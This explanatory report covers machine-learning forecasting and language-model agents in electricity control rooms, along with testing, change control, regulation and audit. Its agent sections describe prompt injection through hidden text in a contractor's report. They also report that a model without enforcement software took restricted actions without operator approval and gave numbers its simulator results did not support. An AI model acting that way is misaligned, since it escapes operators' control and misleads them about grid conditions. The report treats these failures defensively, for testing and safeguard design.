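The gain, *K*, determines how strongly the filter reacts. Suppose the example operator's load suddenly falls by 2,000 MW, and the filter corrects 20% of any error each day. After five days the forecast is still about 655 MW too high, and after ten days about 215 MW. A filter that corrected the whole error at once would adapt in a day, but it would also respond fully to random errors. In normal times, this would raise the standard error from 400 MW to about 566 MW, while the slower filter would raise it to 422 MW.

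The researchers reduced this conflict by telling the filter when the lockdown began, so that it could make one large adjustment and then return to small ones. They also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the old model's weights and adjusts them slightly to fit recent data. The table gives average percentage errors:

| Method | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
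|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter given the start date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

Even the combination had about twice its normal error in the first month. An operator's errors would probably have been larger, because the researchers used recorded temperatures instead of forecasts.

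Italian data helped most at the start. Italy had locked down a week before France, so the researchers applied the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, this reduced the root-mean-square error to 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model. The correction became inaccurate later, when demand recovered faster in Italy than in France. A forecast that treated every day as a Saturday had an error of 6.09% on its own in the first month, but adding it to the combination of forecasts reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because it was too low while the others were too high.

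Adaptive methods also did well in a later crisis. French demand fell about 10% below its historical trend in the winter of 2022–23, when energy prices were very high. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) trained models on data up to 1 September 2022 and tested them on the following six months. The fixed model had an average error of 3.5%, a Kalman filter 1.9% and the paper's continuously updated model 1.5%. Random forests without updates, a common machine-learning method, also had an error of 3.5%.

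He, Uhrweiller and Sick (2026), in *Towards Continuous Power Forecasting*, tested triggered updates to forecasting models for 95 generators, customers and groups of customers in one small region. They trained each model on about 104 days of data, then updated it whenever enough unfamiliar readings had accumulated. This happened about 5 to 13 times on average over the next 570 days, depending on the method. They then tested the final versions on the following month. Models that were never updated had an average error of 16.5% of a site's capacity, compared with 13.5% to 16.1% for the updated models and 14.2% for a model trained on all the earlier data.

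The method that best preserved accuracy on the original 104 days, where its error rose by only 34%, had an error of 15.2% in the final month. The method with the lowest error that month, 13.5%, saw its error on the original data roughly triple. One test month is too little to settle the ranking, especially as errors varied widely between sites, and the ranking could reverse in a season that resembles the original data.

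Old cases are more valuable to a model that calculates power flows, because operators may return to a grid layout they used last year, and the same physical laws will apply. *PowerModelsGAT-AI* (2026) therefore mixes stored cases from earlier grids with new ones when it adapts a model.

### Keeping, down-weighting or dropping crisis data

Developers have to decide whether data from a crisis should influence the next version of a model. They can train on the full history or on a sliding window of recent data, as *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) describes. A sliding window removes old habits from the training data, but old storms are lost too. Weighting records by age has the same problem. If a record loses half its weight each year, data from a storm three years ago has an eighth of the weight of new data.

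Developers should keep data from a crisis when the crisis could recur and the model's inputs identify it. A severe cold snap, for example, could happen again, and the model can identify it because temperature is an input. Developers should keep such days at full weight even when they drop the ordinary days around them.

Developers should **mark or down-weight** data from periods when behaviour changed for a reason that the inputs don't show. Suppose they train the example model on three springs, and a lockdown reduced load by 2,000 MW throughout one of them. Without a marker for the lockdown, the model could forecast about 670 MW too low in a normal spring. An extra input that is 1 during the lockdown and 0 otherwise lets the model learn the difference. If developers can't define such an input, they can give those days less weight.

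Training data should exclude readings that don't measure what the model is meant to predict, for example because a meter failed or operators had disconnected customers.

Developers should archive any usable crisis data they leave out of training, because it can help them test or tune a later model. *Forecasting time series with constraints* chose the settings of its updated model on data from April and May 2020, because the first lockdown was the best available example of a sudden change. Those settings then worked well in the energy crisis. Some developers also train on crisis data. *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024) trained French models on data from 2018 to 2022, including the pandemic and the start of the energy crisis, before testing them on later data.

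### Comparing the old and new versions

Developers should compare a new version with the old one on the same days, using only days that neither version was trained on. This is awkward because the newest records are also the most useful for training. Developers can train a candidate on records up to June, test it on July to December, and then retrain the same design on everything. The final version differs slightly from the one they tested, so it needs a few weeks of shadow running before release.

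Suppose the old version has an average error of 302 MW across all hours, and the new one 280 MW. If the daily difference between their errors has a standard deviation of 150 MW, the average difference over 180 days has a standard error of about 11 MW. The improvement of 22 MW is then about two standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* compared its models with the Diebold–Mariano test, which makes this calculation and can allow for correlation between successive forecasts.

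The operator should still reject this version if the errors look like this:

| Hours | Old version's average error | New version's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 ordinary hours | 300 MW | 260 MW |
| 3 peak hours | 320 MW | 420 MW |
| Whole day | 302 MW | 280 MW |

The reserve has to cover the forecast error at the peak. If errors are normally distributed, the standard error there rises from 400 to about 525 MW. Load would then exceed the forecast by more than the 1,000 MW reserve on about ten days a year instead of two.

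A release rule can prevent this by requiring the new version to be no worse than the old one at peak hours, on holidays and in extreme weather, within a margin that staff set in advance. If staff test ten independent groups at the 5% level, an equally good version has about a 40% chance of failing at least one test. They should also examine every negative flip, such as a day when the old version's error was within the reserve and the new version's was not. When a group has only a few days, examining these flips can be more informative than an average.

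### Vendor updates and change control

A vendor that hosts a model can change it without the operator's knowledge. CISA's recommended contract terms don't specifically include notice of model updates. A contract should therefore require this notice, a version number with each output, and the right to stay on the old version while staff test the new one.

The operator can also check for updates itself, by having software send the vendor's model the same 20 stored sets of inputs each morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. If the model's weights are fixed, the answers should be identical, so any change reveals an update. This test needs an interface that accepts stored inputs, and it doesn't work on a model that updates continuously. It also won't reveal a change by the weather supplier, which can make a load forecast worse even when the load model is the same. The operator has to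 look for those changes in the monthly review of inputs.

Utilities should apply their existing change-control procedures for control-room software to models as well. Every change, including new weights, a different weather feed, a new alarm limit or a longer training period, needs a reason, a test result, a named approver and a plan for reversing it. Staff should make one change at a time where they can. If a new model and a new weather feed start on the same day, staff can't easily tell which one caused the next error. The example operator could also avoid routine releases between December and February, when a mistake would do the most harm.

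### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version that is known to work. CISA recommends maintaining a "known good state" so that staff know when to restore a system from backup. Rolling back a learned model requires the old version's weights, code, input scaling, data feeds, alarm limits and the list of past errors used to set its prediction intervals. If someone cancelled one of its weather feeds after the upgrade, the old version may not run.

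The operator can reduce this risk by running the old version in the background for two or three months after a release. Staff then know that it still works, and they can see each morning whether it would have done better. They can also make the CUSUM chart more sensitive during this period by starting both totals at 2.5 instead of zero. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to about 6.4 days. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, with one every 430 days instead of one every 465.

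Rollback doesn't help if the old version makes the same error, as it would after a lasting change in demand or a sensor failure. An old version can also be out of date, so staff should check its recent errors before restoring it. They should practise and time the whole procedure before each release. If a rollback takes 90 minutes, staff have to start it by 10:30 to have a forecast for the noon decision, and after 10:30 the regression is the safer choice.

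## Language-model assistants and agents in the control room

Staff can compare a load forecast with meter readings a day later, but a large language model's answer may contain several facts, instructions and numbers that nobody ever checks. Developers train the model on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes an answer by doing this repeatedly. An assistant uses the model to answer an operator's questions. An agent also runs other software, such as a power-flow program, reads the results and chooses the next step.

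### What operators use them for

The simplest use is to search procedures. NERC's reliability standards alone run to 1,926 pages, according to *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), and operators must also follow regional and company rules. Usually, search software finds the passages that best match a question and the model writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

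Other tools summarise alarms. EPRI's aLLarMa finds alarms that keep switching on and off, gives novices longer explanations than it gives experts, and since 2026 has suggested basic actions. Summaries are most needed in emergencies. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that operators in Texas could have received over 100,000 alarms a day during the February 2021 storm, compared with about 1,000 normally. This estimate is rough because it is based on the size of the network, not on a count of alarms.

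CAISO uses agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and staff then make the decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, which built the system, and gives no figure for problems the agents missed. If 1% of 500 requests had a problem and the agents missed one problem in ten, they would miss one every two nights on average.

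Language models can also draft reports and switching orders, which list the steps for isolating equipment before maintenance. A qualified person has to check every step of a switching order, because reversing two steps can expose a worker to live equipment. Mistakes in reports are less urgent, and an editor can usually correct them later.

### The eGridGPT design

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, designed eGridGPT to advise control-room operators. Its eleven steps come down to six:

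1. The operator asks a question while the system collects live measurements and N-1 results.
2. A language model proposes actions, which the operator cannot see yet.
3. A digital twin, a simulation of the grid that uses its latest data, tests the proposals.
4. The operator reviews the workable ones and can add complications, such as a failed communication link.
5. The software simulates those too and removes any proposal that would cause serious disruption.
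6. The operator chooses from what is left, or does something else.

If the model proposes opening a line to relieve an overload, the digital twin can show that the power would move to a neighbouring line and overload that one instead. But it can't show that the model answered the wrong question or missed a better action. A dangerous proposal may also pass the twin's check if the twin has the wrong status for a line.

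The only results in the 2024 eGridGPT report come from a different task. Mistral 7B, a small open model, matched equipment names in the EMS with those in planning models in about a minute, a task that usually takes staff several weeks. A simulation of one event using the converted model closely followed the original. This is useful, but staff have time to check a list of names, so the result is little evidence that the language model can give good advice in an emergency.

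By June 2026 the project had an alarm dashboard called SEA-IT, which runs on the user's own computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) still lists accuracy, extreme events and a lack of training data as obstacles, and names no utility using the tool. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by NLR's Ben Kroposki, describes a fully automated link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as the next step. NLR's web page, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, still refers readers to the 2024 report.

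In Kroposki's example, SEA-IT prompts the operator to answer yes or no to three actions: restarting a communication link, rerunning a power flow and redispatching generation. Rerunning a calculation is harmless, but redispatch changes the output of power plants. An operator who has just typed "yes" twice could approve the third request out of habit, so requests that affect equipment should look different and require more than a typed "yes".

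### Errors peculiar to language models

| Error | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | The answer gives a line rating that appears in no document | Ask questions that the documents cannot answer |
| Different answers to the same question | The model recommends opening a line, then advises against it | Ask each question several times |
| Sensitivity to wording | "Can I open line 12?" and "Is it safe to open line 12?" get different answers | Rephrase each question |
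| Omitted condition | The summary includes "close the breaker" but not "after the crew has left" | Score every condition separately |
| Hidden instruction | A contractor's report contains text telling the model to ignore an alarm | Plant harmless instructions in test documents |
| Accumulating tool errors | An agent forgets to restore a line after one study, so its later studies use the wrong grid | Check the simulator's settings after each step |

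A language model's fabrications are easiest to catch when other software has to use its answer. At the panel Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of PNNL said that language models invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions, for example by using the wrong query language. A database will normally reject such a query, but nothing automatically rejects an invented line rating in a paragraph of advice.

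A language model's answers to the same question vary because engineers usually build in some randomness, as CISA explains. Turning it off makes repeated answers more alike, but they can still be wrong, and rewording the question can still change them.

The order of words in a prompt can change how an agent ranks risks. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes agents that ranked line failures by cost before feasibility because the prompt listed cost first. A case is infeasible when the software finds no schedule that keeps the grid within its limits. This often points to a possible blackout, so a power engineer would treat it as more serious than a rise in cost.

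Hidden instructions (prompt injection) work because the model receives both the operator's question and the retrieved documents as text, and may not distinguish instructions in the documents from the operator's own. An attacker may therefore only need to get a document containing such instructions into the search system.

Small error rates add up when an agent works through many steps. If each step is correct 98% of the time and errors are independent, a 20-step study has about a 67% chance of being error-free. An agent that checks its work can recover from some mistakes, but it may build on a wrong result that looks reasonable.

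### Scores on grid tasks

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, tested nine models on 300 questions about 761 simulated devices. The models had to search reports, rules and two years of hourly readings, with at most 50 tool calls and five minutes per question. An answer counted only if every part was correct. The table shows the six best models:

| Model | Readings after an inspection | Applying rules after a fault | Comparing several devices | Average |
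|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.0% | 88.9% | 48.7% | 74.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 80.0% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 63.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-Evolving | 86.7% | 91.1% | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0% | 88.9% | 0.7% | 46.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 55.0% | 82.2% | 2.0% | 46.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 48.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% | 45.5% |

The models failed for different reasons. On the questions about rules, 81% of Qwen3.8-Max's tool calls returned errors, so its low average of 18.3% partly reflects its trouble with these particular tools. On the comparison questions, 97% of Kimi-K3's tool calls worked, and it collected 68% of the evidence it needed. Wang and colleagues attribute its low score there to poor calculation and comparison, although missing a third of the evidence would also spoil many answers.

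Scores were much higher on smaller, self-contained problems. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gave agents one problem from each of 41 types, such as calculating a fault current or scheduling a battery. A program scored each answer by recalculating the physics and ignored the agent's explanation, because a well-written justification can accompany an unsafe relay setting. GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 both averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the published problems. On newly generated problems, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.995 and Composer-2.5 averaged 1.000.

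Four other models, three of them open, averaged 0.66 to 0.93 in a program called OpenCode and 0.44 to 0.85 in another, Aider. GLM-4.6 fell from 0.78 to 0.44 when only the program changed. One error was a fault current a thousand times too small. A utility that keeps its data on its own computers will probably have to choose an open model, so it can't assume it will get the top scores. Each result also comes from a single run on small problems that didn't require a professional simulator.

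A mistake in the benchmark caused the scoring program to mark three agents wrong even though they had correctly located a fault. Staff should check the answer key when every model fails the same question.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests GPT-5.5 and three models run on local computers on a task closer to an engineer's work, searching for dangerous pairs of failures on a 39-node grid. The agent can fully check only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before submitting a list of up to 20. Random checking would find only one or two of the 20 worst pairs on average, so the agent has to use quick screening tools to choose which pairs to check.

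The benchmark distinguishes the pairs an agent has checked from those it only lists. Its "false-safe rate" is the share of dangerous pairs missing from the checked part of the list. But each case has 52 dangerous pairs and the list holds only 20, so even a perfect agent would have a rate of about 62%. An operator using this measure should allow a longer list. Otherwise, the operator can't tell whether the agent missed a danger or ran out of space.

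A good overall result can hide a serious error. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* concludes that its four agents performed well, but the agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took the fewest steps, missed a critical failure.

These scores apply only to the named versions, and developers had replaced several of them by December 2026. Newer models may do much better. An operator should test the exact model and surrounding software it plans to use, and repeat the test when either changes.

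### Testing answers and actions

Staff could test a procedure assistant by writing 100 questions with known answers and listing the conditions each answer must include. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, and some should involve a procedure that a newer version has replaced. Staff would then ask each question ten times in different words.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions ten times each, and 95% of the 1,000 answers are correct. If the errors occur at random, only about 60 of the questions will get ten correct answers. If the model always fails the same five questions, the other 95 will get ten correct answers. Staff can block or rewrite five topics, but if errors occur at random, operators have to check every answer against its source.

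PNNL's GridCoPilot turns questions about extreme temperatures into database queries. All 64 test queries were correct, but this is weaker evidence than a more varied test would give, because the queries followed just two patterns, repeated for 16 regions and two types of event. Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) say in *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* that more varied wording needs further study, and they report failures in which the model's output was cut short.

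Proposed actions also need a simulator check. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) gives an example using GPT-4o, a much older model. The agent saves a copy of the grid so that it can return to the starting point. It then disconnects a line and runs a power flow, which shows excessive voltage at two nodes. It adjusts the generators, runs the power flow again and finds no voltage violations.

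A control room would also need to check line loading and N-1 security after each proposed action. Conventional software should run these checks so the agent cannot skip them. If the grid changes before the operator approves an action, the software should repeat them.

### Permissions for agents

Permissions limit the damage from errors that testing missed. The example operator could set these:

| Resource | What the agent may do |
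|---|---|
| Current procedures | Search and quote them |
| Live measurements | Read a copy outside the control network |
| Power-flow simulator | Run up to 30 studies on its own copy of the grid |
| Switching orders | Save a draft for a qualified person to check and sign |
| Breakers, plant settings and alarm limits | Nothing |

CISA recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. It also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users and other machines.

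Software has to enforce the permissions, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos tested this approach on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026). Their software enforced four rules:

- The agent can use only approved tools.
- It must stop after a fixed number of steps.
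- An operator must approve any action that changes the system, sends a notification or starts an outside process.
- The software, not the model, inserts every number in an answer from the simulator's results.

Each approval works once, for one user, session, tool and set of inputs. Permission to open breaker 12 therefore cannot open breaker 21.

The researchers ran 118 tasks, including attempts to mislead the agent, three times on each of four models. The rules held in all 1,416 runs. When the researchers removed the software, the main model carried out the restricted action without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and only 39.2% of its answers had numbers that the simulator's results supported. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, too little for an operator to notice.

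In 590 runs of the main model, the agent completed 93.7% of tasks, so about 37 runs failed even though the agent followed every rule. An agent can, for example, report the correct flow for line 21 when the operator asked about line 12. The display should therefore show the equipment, time and scenario beside each number.

Such controls are still unusual in research on grid agents. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) finds that earlier work rarely dealt with role-based access, audit records or human validation.

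### Whether language models should make safety decisions

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments. Safety here means preventing physical harm. The guidance warns that language models can fabricate plausible information and may be too unreliable for critical decisions. It says companies typically use them in business networks, possibly on data exported from the control system.

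Builders of these tools argue that operators need help now because they have more data and scenarios to consider than before, often with less experience of unusual conditions. A language model can gather the relevant information, while physics-based tools can still do the calculations. Khuhro says that operators will trust such a system if it shows its evidence and lets them overrule it.

This argument is convincing for procedure searches, because an operator can open the cited passage and check it. It is weaker for alarms and outage reviews, where the worst error is leaving something out. Asked how to detect missed events, the panel recommended comparing the AI with established methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But automation bias weakens that defence if reviewers mainly look at what the agent has flagged. CAISO could measure the problem by planting faulty outage requests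 in a test copy of the system and counting how many the agents and reviewers each miss.

The two sides agree that people should make the final decision, and operators have time to do so when reviewing the next day's outages. Emergency advice is harder to reconcile with the guidance, because an operator with one minute during a flood of alarms can't properly review a suggested redispatch.

Higher benchmark scores alone would not settle the matter. The largest question set in these evaluations has 300 questions, so by the 3/*n* rule even a perfect score would show only that the error rate is below about 1%.

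## What regulators require and auditors can check

As of December 2026, few binding rules specifically cover machine learning models in energy operations. In North America, NERC enforces standards for control-room tools in general, and New York has ordered its utilities to report how they use AI. The EU's main requirements for AI in energy supply don't start until December 2027. CISA's December 2025 guidance, NIST's AI framework and DNV's recommended practice are voluntary, although an operator can make any of them binding on a supplier by contract.

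### NERC's standards

NERC's standards are mandatory in the United States once the federal regulator FERC has approved them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards apply to a tool whether it uses hand-written rules or machine learning.

| Standard | What the operator must do | What it leaves open for a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-010, configuration changes | Keep a baseline of installed software, versions, open ports and patches, and authorise changes to it | Whether new weights count as a change, and whether the new version is less accurate |
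| CIP-004 and CIP-005, access | Authorise each person's access and control remote connections | What an AI agent may do with an authorised account |
| CIP-013, suppliers | Plan for security risks when buying, including notice of incidents and vulnerabilities | Notice that a vendor has retrained its model |
| TOP-001 and IRO-008, real-time assessment | Assess current conditions and possible failures at least every 30 minutes | How many dangerous failures the method may miss |
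| TOP-010 and IRO-018, tool quality | Set criteria for the quality of data and analysis, show operators the quality, and detect a failed alarm processor | What counts as good quality in a model that always returns an answer |
| TOP-002, next-day plans | Plan for expected demand and reserves, with a method for a five-day hourly forecast in extreme cold | How accurate the forecast must be |

The cybersecurity standards, which have codes beginning with CIP, mainly protect systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A screening model inside the EMS would usually qualify. The example operator's day-ahead forecast probably would not, because staff have two hours to review it. A bad forecast could still leave customers without power the next day.

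Even for a tool that qualifies, CIP-010 can miss a model change. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the baseline, so the update may never go through the utility's change process. The standard also requires operators to check that a change has not weakened their security controls, but a retrained model that makes larger errors at the evening peak would pass that check. Operators can track model changes themselves by listing the model's weights file in the baseline, with a version number and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does).

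The standards on tool failure have a similar limit. A monitor that detects a stopped alarm processor would have helped FirstEnergy in 2003, but it would not detect a model that keeps running and returns a wrong number. The requirement to set quality criteria is more useful here. The size of the mismatch is an obvious criterion for a state estimator, but for a learned screening model the operator has to devise one, such as the share of randomly chosen outages on which the model disagrees with a full power flow. An auditor can then ask how often the model failed to meet the criterion and what staff did about it.

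### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In energy, these are systems that their makers intend as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. The duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. From then on, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the system, and build in logging and human oversight. Companies that use the system must monitor it and keep its logs.

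Every company that uses AI, whatever the risk, must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of it. The July amendments make clear that the company need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that only improve efficiency, performance or convenience don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

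The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* place load forecasting outside the high-risk category, because other systems handle the core safety functions. They also exclude 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalance. The Commission accepts that an error in these could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but sees no direct link to harm. Under these examples, the Act's main requirements would not apply to load forecasting, the use with the most public evidence of large errors.

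The examples are hard to apply to fault detection. A system that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it finds them for an operator to check. Many control-room tools do both. In gas, the Commission excludes a model that predicts pipeline maintenance from the high-risk category if independent safety systems keep working. In heating, it excludes patrol robots that can detect problems but not act on them.

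According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system is high-risk under this heading only if the company using it is a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU law. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

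Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amended article does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. A utility that expects to rely on the exemption should get legal advice before setting its retraining schedule.

Buyers should also read a vendor's terms of use. A utility that turns an ordinary product into a high-risk system can take on the maker's duties. The original vendor must then hand over technical documentation and disclose known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

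### Nuclear regulators and NIST

Nuclear regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI. In a joint paper of September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators set out principles for developers instead of new requirements. They advised matching safeguards to the consequences of a failure and to how much the AI does by itself. An American plant operator can make some changes without prior approval, but only after evaluating them against criteria that include the likelihood and consequences of accidents. This evaluation is difficult for a learned model in a safety system because there is no well-established way to calculate the model's failure rate. British operators bear the burden of proof and must justify the safety of their plants in a written safety case.

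NIST is working on voluntary guidance for all critical infrastructure. Its concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 7 April 2026), proposes a "profile" that would apply NIST's general AI framework to industrial control systems. The profile would help operators choose risk-management practices and tell suppliers what they require. The planned topics include testing, fail-safe operation, legacy equipment and "graceful degradation", which means losing performance gradually instead of failing all at once. One example is a plant monitor that checks whether conditions have moved outside the range in which engineers verified it, a range much like an operating envelope.

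The note contains no tests or pass marks. In it, NIST asks companies for examples of AI use, gaps in existing guidance and common points of confusion. The project's web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, was last updated on the day of the note and has a mailing list but no draft profile. An auditor can use the note as a list of topics but cannot yet assess anyone against it.

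### New York's inquiry

New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into AI use by electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). The first stage consists only of written returns, despite the word "audits" in the headline. The commission will compare the utilities' policies with commonly accepted governance frameworks, Utility Dive reported.

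The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must state whether each model is generative or uses older kinds of machine learning. Utilities had 60 days to file their first reports, which puts the deadline in mid-November, and must then report twice a year. Both accounts were published in September, before any filings were due, so they contain no findings.

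National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance. Consolidated Edison told Utility Dive that it uses AI to improve customer service, find equipment problems early, and strengthen inspections and mapping. Neither utility said in its first reply how it tests its models or how often the models are wrong.

The commission defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Taken literally, this definition covers the example operator's regression as well as its neural network. If some utilities list tools like these and others don't, their totals will not be comparable. The returns would be more useful if each entry also stated what decision the model is used for, whether a person reviews its output, how large its worst error was in the past year and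 who can withdraw the model.

### Reconstructing what a system did

Even when a company has a good policy, an auditor needs to be able to find out what a model did on a particular day. An expert told Wilden in October 2026 that most utilities could not reconstruct this. That was a personal judgement rather than a survey result, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. An auditor can test a single company in an afternoon by picking a past forecast and asking staff to reproduce it.

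For the example forecast, the audit log should hold:

- every input as it arrived, with the time
- the model version and its output
- the result of each automatic check
- the forecaster's change, name and reason
- the forecast and reserve that the commitment software received

Storage is not an obstacle. Five hundred inputs of eight bytes each come to four kilobytes a day, or about 1.5 megabytes a year.

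If staff can exactly reproduce 30 randomly chosen forecasts, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share they could not reproduce. But a random sample can easily miss the worst days. If the model was badly wrong on five days in a year, a random sample of 30 days has about a 65% chance of including none of them, so the auditor should examine those five as well.

An agent built on a language model needs a fuller log, including its instructions, the exact documents it retrieved, and each tool call and result. Auditors can't rely on rerunning the agent, because it may give a different answer and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time of an audit. Even a complete log won't fully explain why the model chose an action, and an explanation the model writes afterwards is not a record of how it reached its answer.

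The legal minimum for keeping logs can be too short. Under the EU AI Act, companies must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. A utility that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have January's when it prepared for the next winter. NERC's cybersecurity standards require companies to keep compliance evidence for three years, which is a better minimum for forecasts that are hardest to get right in winter. The staff who run the model should not be able to edit the log.

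### An assurance case for the example forecast

Logs record what happened, but an auditor also has to judge whether the operator has good reason to rely on the model. An assurance case, such as a safety case in the nuclear industry, sets out the operator's reasons as a claim, an argument for it and the evidence.

The example operator with a 20,000 MW peak could claim that load will exceed the model's forecast by more than 1,000 MW on no more than three days a year, and that staff will not rely on the model outside its operating envelope. To support this claim, the operator needs separate evidence that the model is accurate enough inside the envelope, that the fallback works outside it, that checks catch bad data, and that staff will notice if any of this stops being true.

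| Supporting claim | Record the auditor should see | Gap that should stop approval |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets its error limits inside the envelope | Replay on later dates, using weather forecasts as issued, with separate scores for peaks and cold days | Developers used the test period to improve the model |
| The fallback works outside the envelope | The regression's results in past cold snaps, and a timed drill of the switch | Both methods depend on the same weather feed |
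| Bad data will not pass unnoticed | Results of tests with stuck, missing and shifted readings | The checking software can stop without anyone knowing |
| Forecasters can find errors that software misses | Simulator sessions with planted errors | Staff have approved forecasts but never faced a wrong one |
| The model in service is the one staff tested | Matching checksums and a signed change record | The vendor can update the model without notice |
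| Staff will detect a lasting change | Error charts, past alarms and what staff did about them | Nobody on duty has authority to withdraw the model |

The auditor should choose which records to inspect and look for evidence against each claim. For the third claim, the auditor could find the last three sensor failures in the maintenance log and check whether the software flagged them.

A replay may also be too short to support the main claim. Suppose the operator has three years of test data. To show with 95% confidence that large misses occur no more than three times a year, it could have at most three large misses in the whole period. A model with large misses on 0.6% of days, the expected rate, would meet that condition only about one time in ten. The operator should therefore state a lower confidence or find more test data, and should not describe the limit as proved. Misses that cluster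 in one cold snap weaken the evidence further.

A long list of supporting claims can also make an operator overconfident. If the six claims are independent and the operator is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 74% sure that all six are true. More testing of the best-supported claim would barely change that figure, so the operator should test the weakest claim next.

Some gaps justify a narrower approval rather than a refusal. For example, if the test period had no day above 32°C, the operator could lower the envelope's upper limit from 35 to 32°C until it has more data. The operator should also review the case after every retraining, since the first and fifth claims apply to only one version of the model.

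### The objection that cases become paperwork

Critics of assurance cases argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will collect evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by an assumption that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. The safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

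An energy company could easily make the same mistake. If a load-forecasting model has worked for three mild winters, managers may treat its assurance case as a formality before release. A consultant can also fill in the table above with plausible documents that no forecaster has read.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, make them shorter and clearer, and have the people who run the equipment write them. His findings support keeping them, because anyone who checked the list of open hazards in the Nimrod case would have seen that the case was unfinished. Part of the failure was accepting it anyway. But there is little direct evidence that assurance cases reduce accidents, so an operator should not treat a completed case as a safeguard in itself.

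The example operator could keep its case to a few pages and have the duty forecasters write the parts about their own work. It could also ask an engineer from outside the project to argue that the main claim is false, and require a written answer to each objection before release. If no objection delays a release or narrows the envelope over several releases, managers should check whether the reviewer has enough time, information and authority.
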